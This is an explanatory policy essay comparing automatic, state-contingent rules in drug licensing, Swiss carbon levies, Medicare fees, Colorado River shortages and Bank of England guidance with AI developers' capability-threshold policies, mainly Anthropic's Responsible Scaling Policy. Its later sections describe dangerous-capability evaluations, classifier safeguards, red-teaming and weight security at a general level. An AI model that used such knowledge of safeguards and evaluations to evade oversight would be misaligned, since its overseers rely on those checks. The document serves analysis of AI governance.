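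The law also leaves the default where it was. If the trial fails and the FDA does nothing, the drug stays on the market.

### Who has to act

A licence can either remain valid until someone revokes it or expire unless someone renews it. The same choice arises in proposals to let governments block AI models.

| Licence | What has to happen for it to end | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | The FDA withdraws it, or the company gives it up | The drug stays |
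| EU conditional authorisation | The Commission refuses renewal, or the company does not apply | The drug stays while an application is pending |
| Licence that truly lapses | The end date passes | The drug leaves |

Under European law, an ordinary authorisation lapses automatically if the medicine is not on the market for three years in a row, according to training material from EUPATI. No patient loses a treatment and no company loses sales when that happens, which evidently makes an automatic end easier for lawmakers to accept.

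The European Commission chose not to let conditional licences lapse in the same way because a late committee decision could deprive patients of a drug that works. Whether that is worse than leaving a useless drug on sale depends on how many drugs turn out to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year on a working drug gives patients 1 unit of benefit, and a year on a useless one does them 0.3 units of harm through side effects and wasted money. If the licence stands until revoked, a useless drug stays on sale for an extra 2.5 years, as long as Makena did after the FDA proposed withdrawing it. If the licence lapses, a useless drug leaves the market on time, but slow officials keep a working one off it for half a year.

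When half of all drugs work, the standing licence has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.375, and the lapsing licence has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The losses are equal when 60% of drugs work, and above that the standing licence is better. So the lapsing licence is better for drugs with the weakest early evidence, which are also the most likely to receive a conditional licence.

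The calculation leaves out how companies would respond. Under a standing licence, the company profits from delay. If the licence lapses at a deadline, the company loses its sales, so it has a reason to recruit patients quickly and answer the regulator's questions. This incentive may matter more than the time saved on any one withdrawal. But it works only if companies believe the deadline will be enforced, and a committee that can extend it every year will come under pressure to do so. Translarna's licence came up for renewal every year and lasted more than ten years.

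A regulator could soften the lapse by applying it only to new patients. The EMA did something similar in January 2024, when it advised doctors not to start new patients on Translarna while the procedure continued. Families already using the drug would have less reason to fight such a rule, though some would go on taking something that probably doesn't work. For Makena, the rule would have been nearly the same as full withdrawal within nine months, because women took the drug only while pregnant.

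## Do automatic rules hold when they become costly?

A drug licence that lapsed unless officials renewed it would be an automatic rule. Lawmakers have been reluctant to write such rules for medicines that patients are using, but they have written them for taxes, doctors' fees and water. Three of the four rules in this section were set to take effect unless someone stopped them. The fourth was a promise by the Bank of England to hold its interest rate down at least until unemployment fell to a stated figure. The four were picked because they ended differently, so they illustrate how a rule can hold or fail but are not evidence of how often automatic rules succeed.

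### Switzerland's levy on heating fuels

Switzerland charges a levy on thermal fuels, the legal term for fossil fuels burned for heat, such as heating oil and natural gas. The levy started at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2008 and rose to 36 francs in 2010. The signpost is the country's emissions from thermal fuels in a given year, as a percentage of the 1990 level. If emissions are above a threshold, the levy rises about a year after that year ends. droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012), a translation of the rule, gives the schedule for the later increases.

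| From January | Emissions test | Prescribed levy per tonne | Actual levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2012 emissions above 79% | 60 francs | 60 francs |
| 2016 | 2014 emissions above 76%, or above 78% | 72 francs, or 84 francs | 84 francs |
| 2018 | 2016 emissions above 73%, or above 76% | 96 francs, or 120 francs | 96 francs |
| 2022 | 2020 emissions above 67% | 120 francs | 120 francs |

Missing the target by more could therefore bring a bigger increase, as it did in 2016. The last increase followed a narrow miss. Swissinfo reported that emissions in 2020 were 31% below the 1990 level, short of the 33% target.

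The signpost was well chosen because the rule measures the same thermal-fuel emissions that the levy is meant to reduce. According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics*, the government also corrects the emissions figure for the weather. Without that correction, a mild winter could have prevented a levy increase even if nobody had insulated a house or replaced a boiler.

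The increases were also fairly easy to bear. Burning a litre of heating oil releases about 2.65 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the 2022 increase of 24 francs a tonne added about 6 centimes a litre, or about 127 francs a year for a household that burned 2,000 litres. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy* explains that most of the revenue goes back to the public and businesses, regardless of how much energy they use. A household that burns little fuel can therefore get back more than it pays.

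The increases needed no new vote, but parliament had set a maximum of 120 francs. A revised climate law would have raised the maximum to 210 francs, but Swiss voters narrowly rejected it in June 2021. Weeks later, the emissions figures for 2020 came out, and the existing rule raised the levy to 120 francs. It has stayed there since, and the law provides for no further increase, even if emissions miss another target.

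The rule held, but this doesn't show that the levy was high enough. Emissions fell but were above the threshold at every test in the table. The figures also can't separate the levy's effect from that of better boilers and buildings that people would have paid for anyway.

### Medicare's formula for doctors' fees

Medicare pays doctors a set fee for each service. This limits the price of each service but not the number of services, so total spending can still grow quickly. According to Hahn and Mulvey (2013), in *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, Congress enacted a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate in 1997 for this reason. The formula set a target for total spending on doctors' services that rose with the national economy. If spending exceeded the target, all fees were due for a cut.

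Congress let the formula's 4.8% cut take effect in 2002 but never allowed another. The Congressional Research Service (2015) counts 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 that overrode the prescribed cuts, or about one every eight months. The longest override lasted two years, while two of those passed in 2010 lasted one month each.

Postponing a cut made the next one larger, because the formula counted past overspending as well as the current year's. Suppose, in a simplified example, that the target is $100 billion a year and doctors' services cost $105 billion. If Congress waives the cut for four years without raising the target, the total excess grows to $20 billion, and spending is still $5 billion a year too high. The real formula recovered the money more gradually, but many of the overrides only postponed cuts. By early 2015, according to Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment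 reform and the SGR*, doctors faced a cut of 21.2%, more than four times the one Congress had accepted in 2002.

The trigger was also only weakly tied to what Congress wanted. Congress hoped that doctors would avoid unnecessary services, but the cuts applied to every doctor at the same rate. A doctor who ordered an extra test kept the whole fee and shared the resulting cut with doctors across the country, while one who ordered fewer tests lost income at once and still faced the same cut. Brookings points out that the target was not tied to quality or access to care either. The target grew more slowly in a recession, even though patients were no healthier.

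Even so, the formula had some effect after Congress stopped obeying it. Official budget forecasts assumed that the cuts would happen, so each override counted as new spending, and Congress usually looked for savings to pay for it. American Action Forum's *Explaining the Medicare Sustainable Growth Rate* puts these savings at $165 billion in total. On this view, the rule in effect had an escape clause that let Congress set a cut aside if it found the money elsewhere. But the think tank also thought that the formula could not be fixed and that repeatedly looking for savings could lead to poor policy.

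Congress was slow to replace the formula even after it stopped using it. Several bills would have replaced it, but none passed both houses (Congressional Research Service, *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, 2014), and in April 2014 Congress passed another twelve-month override instead. It finally repealed the formula in 2015, and the 21.2% cut never took effect. The new law replaced this state-contingent rule with a fixed plan of yearly fee changes written into the statute (American Medical Association, *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*).

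### The Colorado River's shortage tiers

In a normal year, Arizona, California and Nevada are allowed to use a total of 7.5 million acre-feet of water from the lower Colorado River. An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1,230 cubic metres. The water comes from Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. Lake Mead receives most of its water from Lake Powell, upstream behind Glen Canyon Dam.

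Before 2007, the federal government had never declared a shortage on the lower Colorado River, and farmers and cities could not tell when it would declare one or how much water they would lose. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007) set out three shortage tiers. Each August, the department would project Lake Mead's level for the following 1 January and apply the matching tier for the year.

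| Projected level of Lake Mead | Water for the three states | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 7.167 million acre-feet | 0.333 million |
| 1,025 to 1,050 feet | 7.083 million acre-feet | 0.417 million |
| Below 1,025 feet | 7.0 million acre-feet | 0.5 million |

Arizona and Nevada took all of these cuts, under an agreement they signed in February 2007. California kept its full 4.4 million acre-feet in every tier.

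The rule was first tested fourteen years later, in August 2021, when the projected water level for the next January fell below 1,075 feet and the government declared the first shortage for 2022. By then a 2019 agreement, the Drought Contingency Plan, had added further reductions to the tiers. Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet, about 18% of its normal share, and Nevada lost 21,000. Central Arizona's farmers had to leave fields unplanted or pump more groundwater, but the rule took effect on schedule. It continued to do so, and the first tier was in force again in 2025 and 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Natural Resources.

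#### An emergency beyond the tiers

The cuts were far too small for the drought. In June 2022, Camille Touton, head of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, told a Senate committee that Lake Powell and Lake Mead together were at 28% of capacity. In her written statement, Touton (2022) said the system was "at a tipping point". She said water users had to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet to protect critical levels in 2023. The deepest cut in the 2007 guidelines was 0.5 million acre-feet, and even with the 2019 additions the three states would have given up only 1.1 million.

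Touton gave the river's seven states 60 days to agree on a plan and warned that the bureau would otherwise impose cuts, as the Denver Gazette's *Reclamation official tells Colorado River states to conserve up to 4 million* (2022) reported. The deadline passed without an agreement, and the bureau did not impose the cuts. A snowy winter then eased the pressure. The three lower states later offered to save up to 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, mostly in return for federal payments. The tiers would have required much smaller cuts, but without payment.

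Unlike in the Medicare case, nobody overrode the tiers. Officials applied the prescribed cuts, but the lake kept falling. Evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead total about 1.3 million acre-feet a year, and even the deepest cut in the 2007 rules covered less than half of that. Below 1,025 feet, the prescribed cut stayed the same as the lake fell further.

Part of the problem dated from the 1920s, when the states and the federal government divided the river on the assumption that its flow averaged 16.4 million acre-feet a year. The actual average from 1906 to 2024 was about 14.6 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responding to Drought in the Colorado River Basin*. The tiered cuts could delay the effects of that mistake but were too small to correct it.

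The shortage tiers also depended on the level of Lake Mead, but some of the most urgent danger was at Lake Powell. If Powell falls below 3,490 feet, its dam can no longer generate power, and all the water has to pass through outlets that engineers do not trust for long periods. To prevent this, since 2021 the government has held water back in Powell and released more from reservoirs upstream. Holding water back leaves less for Lake Mead, which can push it towards a deeper shortage.

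#### What replaces the tiers

The 2007 guidelines expire at the end of 2026. The Interior Secretary brought the governors of the seven states together several times, but the states could not agree on a replacement. The government issued its own in August 2026. That month, after a winter with the lowest snowpack on record, the two reservoirs together held only 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began filling in 1963.

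The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) runs until 2036 and sets only outer limits. The cut for the three lower states can be as large as 3 million acre-feet a year, six times the deepest cut in the 2007 guidelines. Within those limits, the department intends to set the actual cuts two years at a time, after consulting the states and tribes.

The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) prescribe a cut of 1.25 million acre-feet in each of 2027 and 2028. Under a planned agreement among three states, Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. If the states do not sign it, the Secretary of the Interior will divide the same total according to existing law. The Arizona Daily Star noted that the three states had already offered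 essentially the same total.

The cut no longer depends on the level of Lake Mead. If the lake looks likely to fall below 1,010 feet within a year, the Secretary must consult the states and tribes, but no further cut follows automatically. The lower river now has a fixed plan with compulsory consultation instead of an automatic rule. Lake Powell still has a more detailed rule tied to its projected level, which sets the initial yearly release at between 7 and 8.23 million acre-feet. Officials can reduce the release to 6 million to keep the lake above 3,510 feet.

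The department had considered automatic rules that covered a much wider range. One set, based on a proposal from conservation groups, allowed cuts of up to 4 million acre-feet, depending on recent river flows and the water stored in seven reservoirs. Those rules would have addressed both the small cuts and the focus on a single lake. The department chose short-term guidelines instead because it wanted to respond to changing conditions and leave room for the states to reach an agreement. It had concluded that the existing agreements "have not sufficiently reduced risk".

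The change gives up much of the predictability that the 2007 guidelines were meant to provide. Under those guidelines, water users could see years ahead how much water they would lose at each lake level. A farmer in Arizona now knows the total cut for two years, but the cut in 2029 could be anything up to 3 million acre-feet.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

By August 2013, the Bank of England had kept its interest rate at 0.5% for more than four years. The economy was starting to recover, and the Bank did not want the expectation of higher rates soon to discourage households and businesses from spending. That month, its Monetary Policy Committee announced that it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%.

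The committee said the promise would no longer apply if it expected inflation to be 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months, if the public's expectations of future inflation were no longer firmly anchored, or if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a threat to the financial system that it could not contain by other means.

The Bank thought that unemployment would probably take about three years to fall to 7%. In the three months to February 2014, it was 6.9%. The threshold was meant to indicate an economy with little spare capacity, in which further growth would start to push up wages and prices. But pay was still rising more slowly than prices, many part-time workers wanted longer hours, and the Bank estimated that the economy could produce 1% to 1.5% more without strain.

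The Bank had expected output per worker to recover, but it did not. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose unemployment starts at 7.8%, and over a year output grows by 2.5% and the labour force by 0.8%. If output per worker rises by 1.5%, employers need only about 1% more workers, and unemployment falls to about 7.6%. If output per worker does not grow at all, they need 2.5% more workers, and unemployment falls to about 6.2%. Unemployment therefore passes the threshold within the year only if productivity stagnates, which is bad for the economy.

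The mistake did little direct harm because reaching 7% unemployment did not trigger an automatic rate rise. The Bank had said only that it would reconsider the interest rate at that threshold. In February 2014, with unemployment close to 7%, the committee replaced the guidance with a broader description of the spare capacity it wanted used up and said any rate increases would be gradual. It did not raise the rate above 0.5% until August 2018.

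The Bank therefore kept its promise and used its discretion once the promise ended. If the rule had required an increase at 7%, the committee would have had to raise rates while pay was falling behind prices, or break its word within a year. But the 7% figure was a poor guide for planning. A business that expected three years of low rates might have been alarmed when unemployment fell so quickly, and one that expected rates to rise at 7% would have been more than four years too early.

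None of the exceptions applied, because they covered reasons for raising rates sooner than promised. Instead, unemployment unexpectedly reached the threshold before the economy was ready for higher rates.

### Why some held and others did not

| Rule | Who bears the cost | If nobody acts | Does the trigger track the goal? | Do the responses cover the range reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss levy | Users of heating fuel, who get much of it back | The levy rises | Yes | Only up to 120 francs |
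| Medicare formula | Doctors, and patients if doctors turn them away | Fees fall | Poorly | Yes, but with cuts that Congress would not accept |
| Colorado tiers | At first Arizona and Nevada | Officials apply the next tier | Partly: it leaves out Lake Powell | No |
| Bank of England guidance | Savers while rates stay low | The rate stays at 0.5% | Not after productivity stalled | Nothing prescribed below 7% |

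Automatic rules are supposed to be strong because they take effect unless opponents change the law. The Medicare formula had this default, but its opponents got a new law through Congress 17 times to override it. Opponents of the Swiss levy would also have had to change the rules to stop an increase, yet the levy went up on schedule. The default therefore cannot explain the different outcomes on its own.

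The size and spread of the cost probably explain more of the difference. Swiss households paid a little more for fuel and got some of the money back. American doctors would have lost a fifth of their Medicare fees, and every member of Congress had doctors and elderly patients as constituents. The taxpayers who would have gained from the cuts had much less reason to write to Congress about them. Each postponed Medicare cut also made the next harder to accept, whereas skipping a Swiss increase would not have made the next one larger.

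Arizona and Nevada accepted substantial losses on the Colorado. They had agreed on how to share the losses before the government had ever declared a shortage, while nobody knew when the first would come. The tiers also required much smaller cuts than the river needed. Larger cuts would have protected the lake better, but the two states might not have agreed to them, or might have fought them when they came due. The deadlock of 2022 suggests that larger cuts would have been hard to agree on, though by then the states were bargaining over a loss only months away.

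Making a response mild enough for people to accept can therefore make it too weak to solve the problem. The Swiss levy partly avoided this by rising in steps from 12 to 120 francs over fourteen years, which gave people time to adjust before each increase. Such a gradual schedule works only if the problem can wait, and Touton gave the states 60 days.

When a trigger no longer tracks its goal, overriding the rule may be the right thing to do. The Bank left rates unchanged at the 7% threshold because of what it had learned about productivity. Congress could also argue that a 21.2% cut would punish careful doctors along with wasteful ones. But members who made that argument would have had reason to oppose the cut even under a good formula, so their votes alone do not show whether they were correcting a bad trigger or avoiding a painful decision.

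Rule writers can allow for some of this drift. Swiss officials knew that winters vary, so they corrected the emissions figure for the weather. The Bank could have caught the problem by requiring both unemployment of 7% and pay rising faster than prices. But it would have had to foresee stalled productivity, and each added condition makes a promise harder for the public to follow.

None of the four rules still works as first written. Swiss households pay a flat 120 francs a tonne, Medicare's fee changes are fixed by law, the lower Colorado states face the same cut in 2027 whatever the level of Lake Mead, and the Bank decides its interest rate at each meeting. Lawmakers abolished only the Medicare formula. The Swiss schedule ran out of steps and the Colorado tiers expired. Extending them would have taken a new agreement, but Swiss voters did not approve one and the seven states did not reach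 one.

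## What happened to AI companies' capability thresholds?

The Swiss levy, Medicare's formula and the Colorado tiers all had the force of law. AI companies wrote their first state-contingent rules voluntarily, and each company could rewrite its own at any time. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar rules. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies.

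### From a dangerous ability to a delay

Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment works through one example of an if-then commitment, on chemical and biological weapons. The fear is that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser and so enable many more people to build such a weapon. If a model has that capability, the developer commits to having safeguards in place, and to delaying if they aren't ready.

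The capability threshold in the example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably keep determined users from getting the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky expects that in practice this means pausing development once there are signs that the threshold is close.

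The next step is to test whether the model has the ability. In an ideal test, reasonably talented people with some money, basic equipment and the model would try to build and release a weapon, and their results would be compared with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. They can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model, note where people need the most help, and write questions about those points for a real model. In 2024 the most common tests were simpler, such as quizzes on chemistry and biology.

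Passing a quiz is easier than building a weapon, so a quiz is informative mainly when the model does badly. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has crossed the threshold. A model that has crossed it is certain to pass the quiz, and a model that has not has an 80% chance of passing. If the model fails, the developer can rule out the danger. If it passes, the chance that it has crossed the threshold rises only to 35%. As models improve, they pass more of the quick tests, and developers are left with expensive ones that take months.

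Test results can also understate or overstate a model's capabilities. A model that seems harmless may do much better with different prompts or extra tools, and one that seems dangerous may only have memorised similar questions.

Karnofsky's answer is a buffer, which makes the safeguards due when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold. The Thames planners can calculate such a buffer, but AI developers find it harder. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the number in 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

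### Three early frameworks

By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published fairly detailed frameworks. Karnofsky's primer compares them.

| Company, mid-2024 | How it set thresholds | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms | Listed safeguards for each level, with a pause if they were not ready |
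| OpenAI | Ratings from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk | No deployment if the risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, and no further development if it stayed above "high" |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | A range of possible safeguards, chosen case by case, with a hold on development or extra precautions if they were late |

Anthropic and OpenAI tied specific responses to specific capability levels. Google DeepMind named the capabilities but left the choice of safeguards for later, so its framework was closer to a forced decision. It planned to match safeguards to levels in a later version. Anthropic has since moved away from matching them in advance. In its current policy, it calls lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make for the model's safety.

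Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. Under the current policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

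### Anthropic's promise and its exits

Anthropic presented its 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy described the third safety level, ASL-3, in some detail. At that level, Anthropic had to keep thieves without state backing from stealing the weights and take strong measures against misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels for later and promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had built a model at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for ASL-4. The Colorado tiers had a similar gap below their lowest step.

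The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, of October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards, though it said it would also invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

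An escape clause like Lohmann's has to carry a penalty large enough to deter its use in ordinary circumstances. The 2023 clause met that condition, because few people would have believed a false claim that the world was about to end. The change made the clause much easier to use, because competitors with weaker safeguards are common in a fast-moving industry and Anthropic asked for regulation anyway. From late 2024 on, the promise to pause was therefore much weaker than it looked to readers who had missed the footnote.

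#### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. But since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to add safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below a threshold, which it could no longer do.

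The safeguards included classifier guards (AI filters that screen conversations for dangerous content), outside testers paid to get past them, and tighter security around the model weights. This is the clearest case of one of these rules working as intended. The company treated an ambiguous result as a reason to act, and the safeguards were ready because people had spent a long time preparing them. The primer quotes an earlier Anthropic statement that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

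There are two reasons not to make too much of this. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic could release the model and its promise to delay was never tested. Anthropic had also narrowed the requirement earlier that month. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that a terrorist would be more likely to trick a public chatbot than to recruit one of the few employees able to steal the weights. But an organisation that revises a standard in the same month it has to meet it will appear to be fitting the standard to what it has built.

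### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, including ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological misuse. The more demanding standards for future models became recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. One of these is RAND Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers.

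Anthropic also dropped a requirement that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Instead, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are not "hard commitments".

Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might produce the same safeguards if every company knew exactly what the others were doing, but companies know little about one another, so the default often decides the outcome, as it does with drug licences.

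### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

#### Tests that settle nothing

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, it has struggled to define a threshold for automated AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two in February 2026, and revised the definition in April and again in July. In the July change log, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

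This is a good reason to stop naming particular tests and controls years ahead. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had shown in May 2025 how to act on an ambiguous result, by assuming that the model has crossed the threshold unless the evidence rules it out. That approach becomes harder to sustain as the response gets more disruptive, since a company could lose its place in the market through an unnecessary pause, while an unnecessary filter annoys some users.

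The new policy also doesn't remove the ambiguity. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. People will now have to agree on whether an argument is strong, after failing to agree on whether a model had passed a test.

#### Rivals who do not stop

Anthropic's main justification was competition. It argues in the policy that the total risk depends on every developer, so if Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

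Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. The loss of the promise alarmed them less because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. But a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have pushed governments and other companies to act. A report that says the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for regulation harder than it has.

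They describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. A fourth option follows from Lohmann's argument. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and made setting it aside damaging to its reputation, for instance by requiring the board and the trust to vote publicly each time. The current policy does require their approval when a decision rests largely on competitors' risks, but the board and the trust approve a Risk Report rather than a breach of a promise, so the company's reputation suffers less.

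#### Safeguards that one company cannot build

Some of the old commitments may have been impossible to meet. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's view that the highest security standard in RAND's scheme, Level 5, is out of reach for now. A company that promises not to proceed without a safeguard it cannot build has promised to stop indefinitely, and the 2023 policy was probably not meant to promise that.

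Anthropic could have committed to a level of effort even where it could not guarantee results. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals in the Roadmap, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have met either kind of commitment on its own without giving up much, and outsiders could have checked whether it did.

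#### The incentive not to look

Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have obliged Anthropic to spend heavily or stop work. The people who interpreted the tests worked for Anthropic, so they had a reason to find that the model was still below the threshold, like the biased official in the earlier numerical example.

Some evidence supports this argument. In November 2026, with much less at stake under the new policy, Anthropic declared in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. But it had also acted against its short-term interest under the old policy, when it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model needed them. One declaration under each policy is too little to show that the change made Anthropic more candid. And if a company becomes candid about a trigger only after removing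 most of the consequences, the trigger still provides information but no longer does much to control what the company does.

#### What the change did to trust

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but they became more positive as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports, partly because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering anything in return.

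They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic. Many readers had taken the pause for a binding promise, and Anthropic had not corrected them. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't. He also doubts the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which it leads the field and others copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that a leading company also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

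Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise looks like time inconsistency, because the company made the promise when a pause was unlikely and withdrew it when a pause was becoming conceivable. It also looks like learning, because between 2023 and 2026 the company found out how hard the tests and safeguards were. The October 2024 footnote slightly favours time inconsistency, because it shows that Anthropic was already loosening the promise while still presenting it as firm.

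### What the policy still makes conditional

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 added that the company might pause even when the policy does not require it, and version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The newest version listed on Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, is version 3.4, from July.

An appendix to that version contains what is left of the if-then commitments about delay. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

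| If | Then Anthropic will |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
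| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |

In the first two rows, Anthropic promises a delay when it is well ahead or when all its serious competitors are careful. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Under the first promise, the delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead.

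The conditions are also hard to observe. To apply them, Anthropic has to know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are and how well those companies protect them. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that in many cases it "will not have enough information" and will have to use its judgement. Athey and colleagues' result suggests leaving some freedom to a decision-maker who knows more than the public, but here Anthropic lacks much of the information too.

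### A threshold crossed by forecast

The threshold for automated AI research matters most for these promises, and Anthropic can meet it in two ways. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. In the second case, automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

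In the policy's example of doubling, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, they would make two years' gains in one, for an 81-fold gain.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to an unredacted version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a yearly gain of about 76 instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

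Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent analysis that found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A comparison with the previous year is not enough to show that the policy's threshold was met, although the finding sounds similar to it, because the threshold depends on how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Nobody can observe that, so the data could not have settled such a close case.

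*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through three versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

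Acting on a forecast is sensible when the evidence arrives late. Zinner points out that by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind the tested models is already finished. The Environment Agency also acts on forecasts for Thames Barrier closures, but anyone can see the Met Office's projections. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

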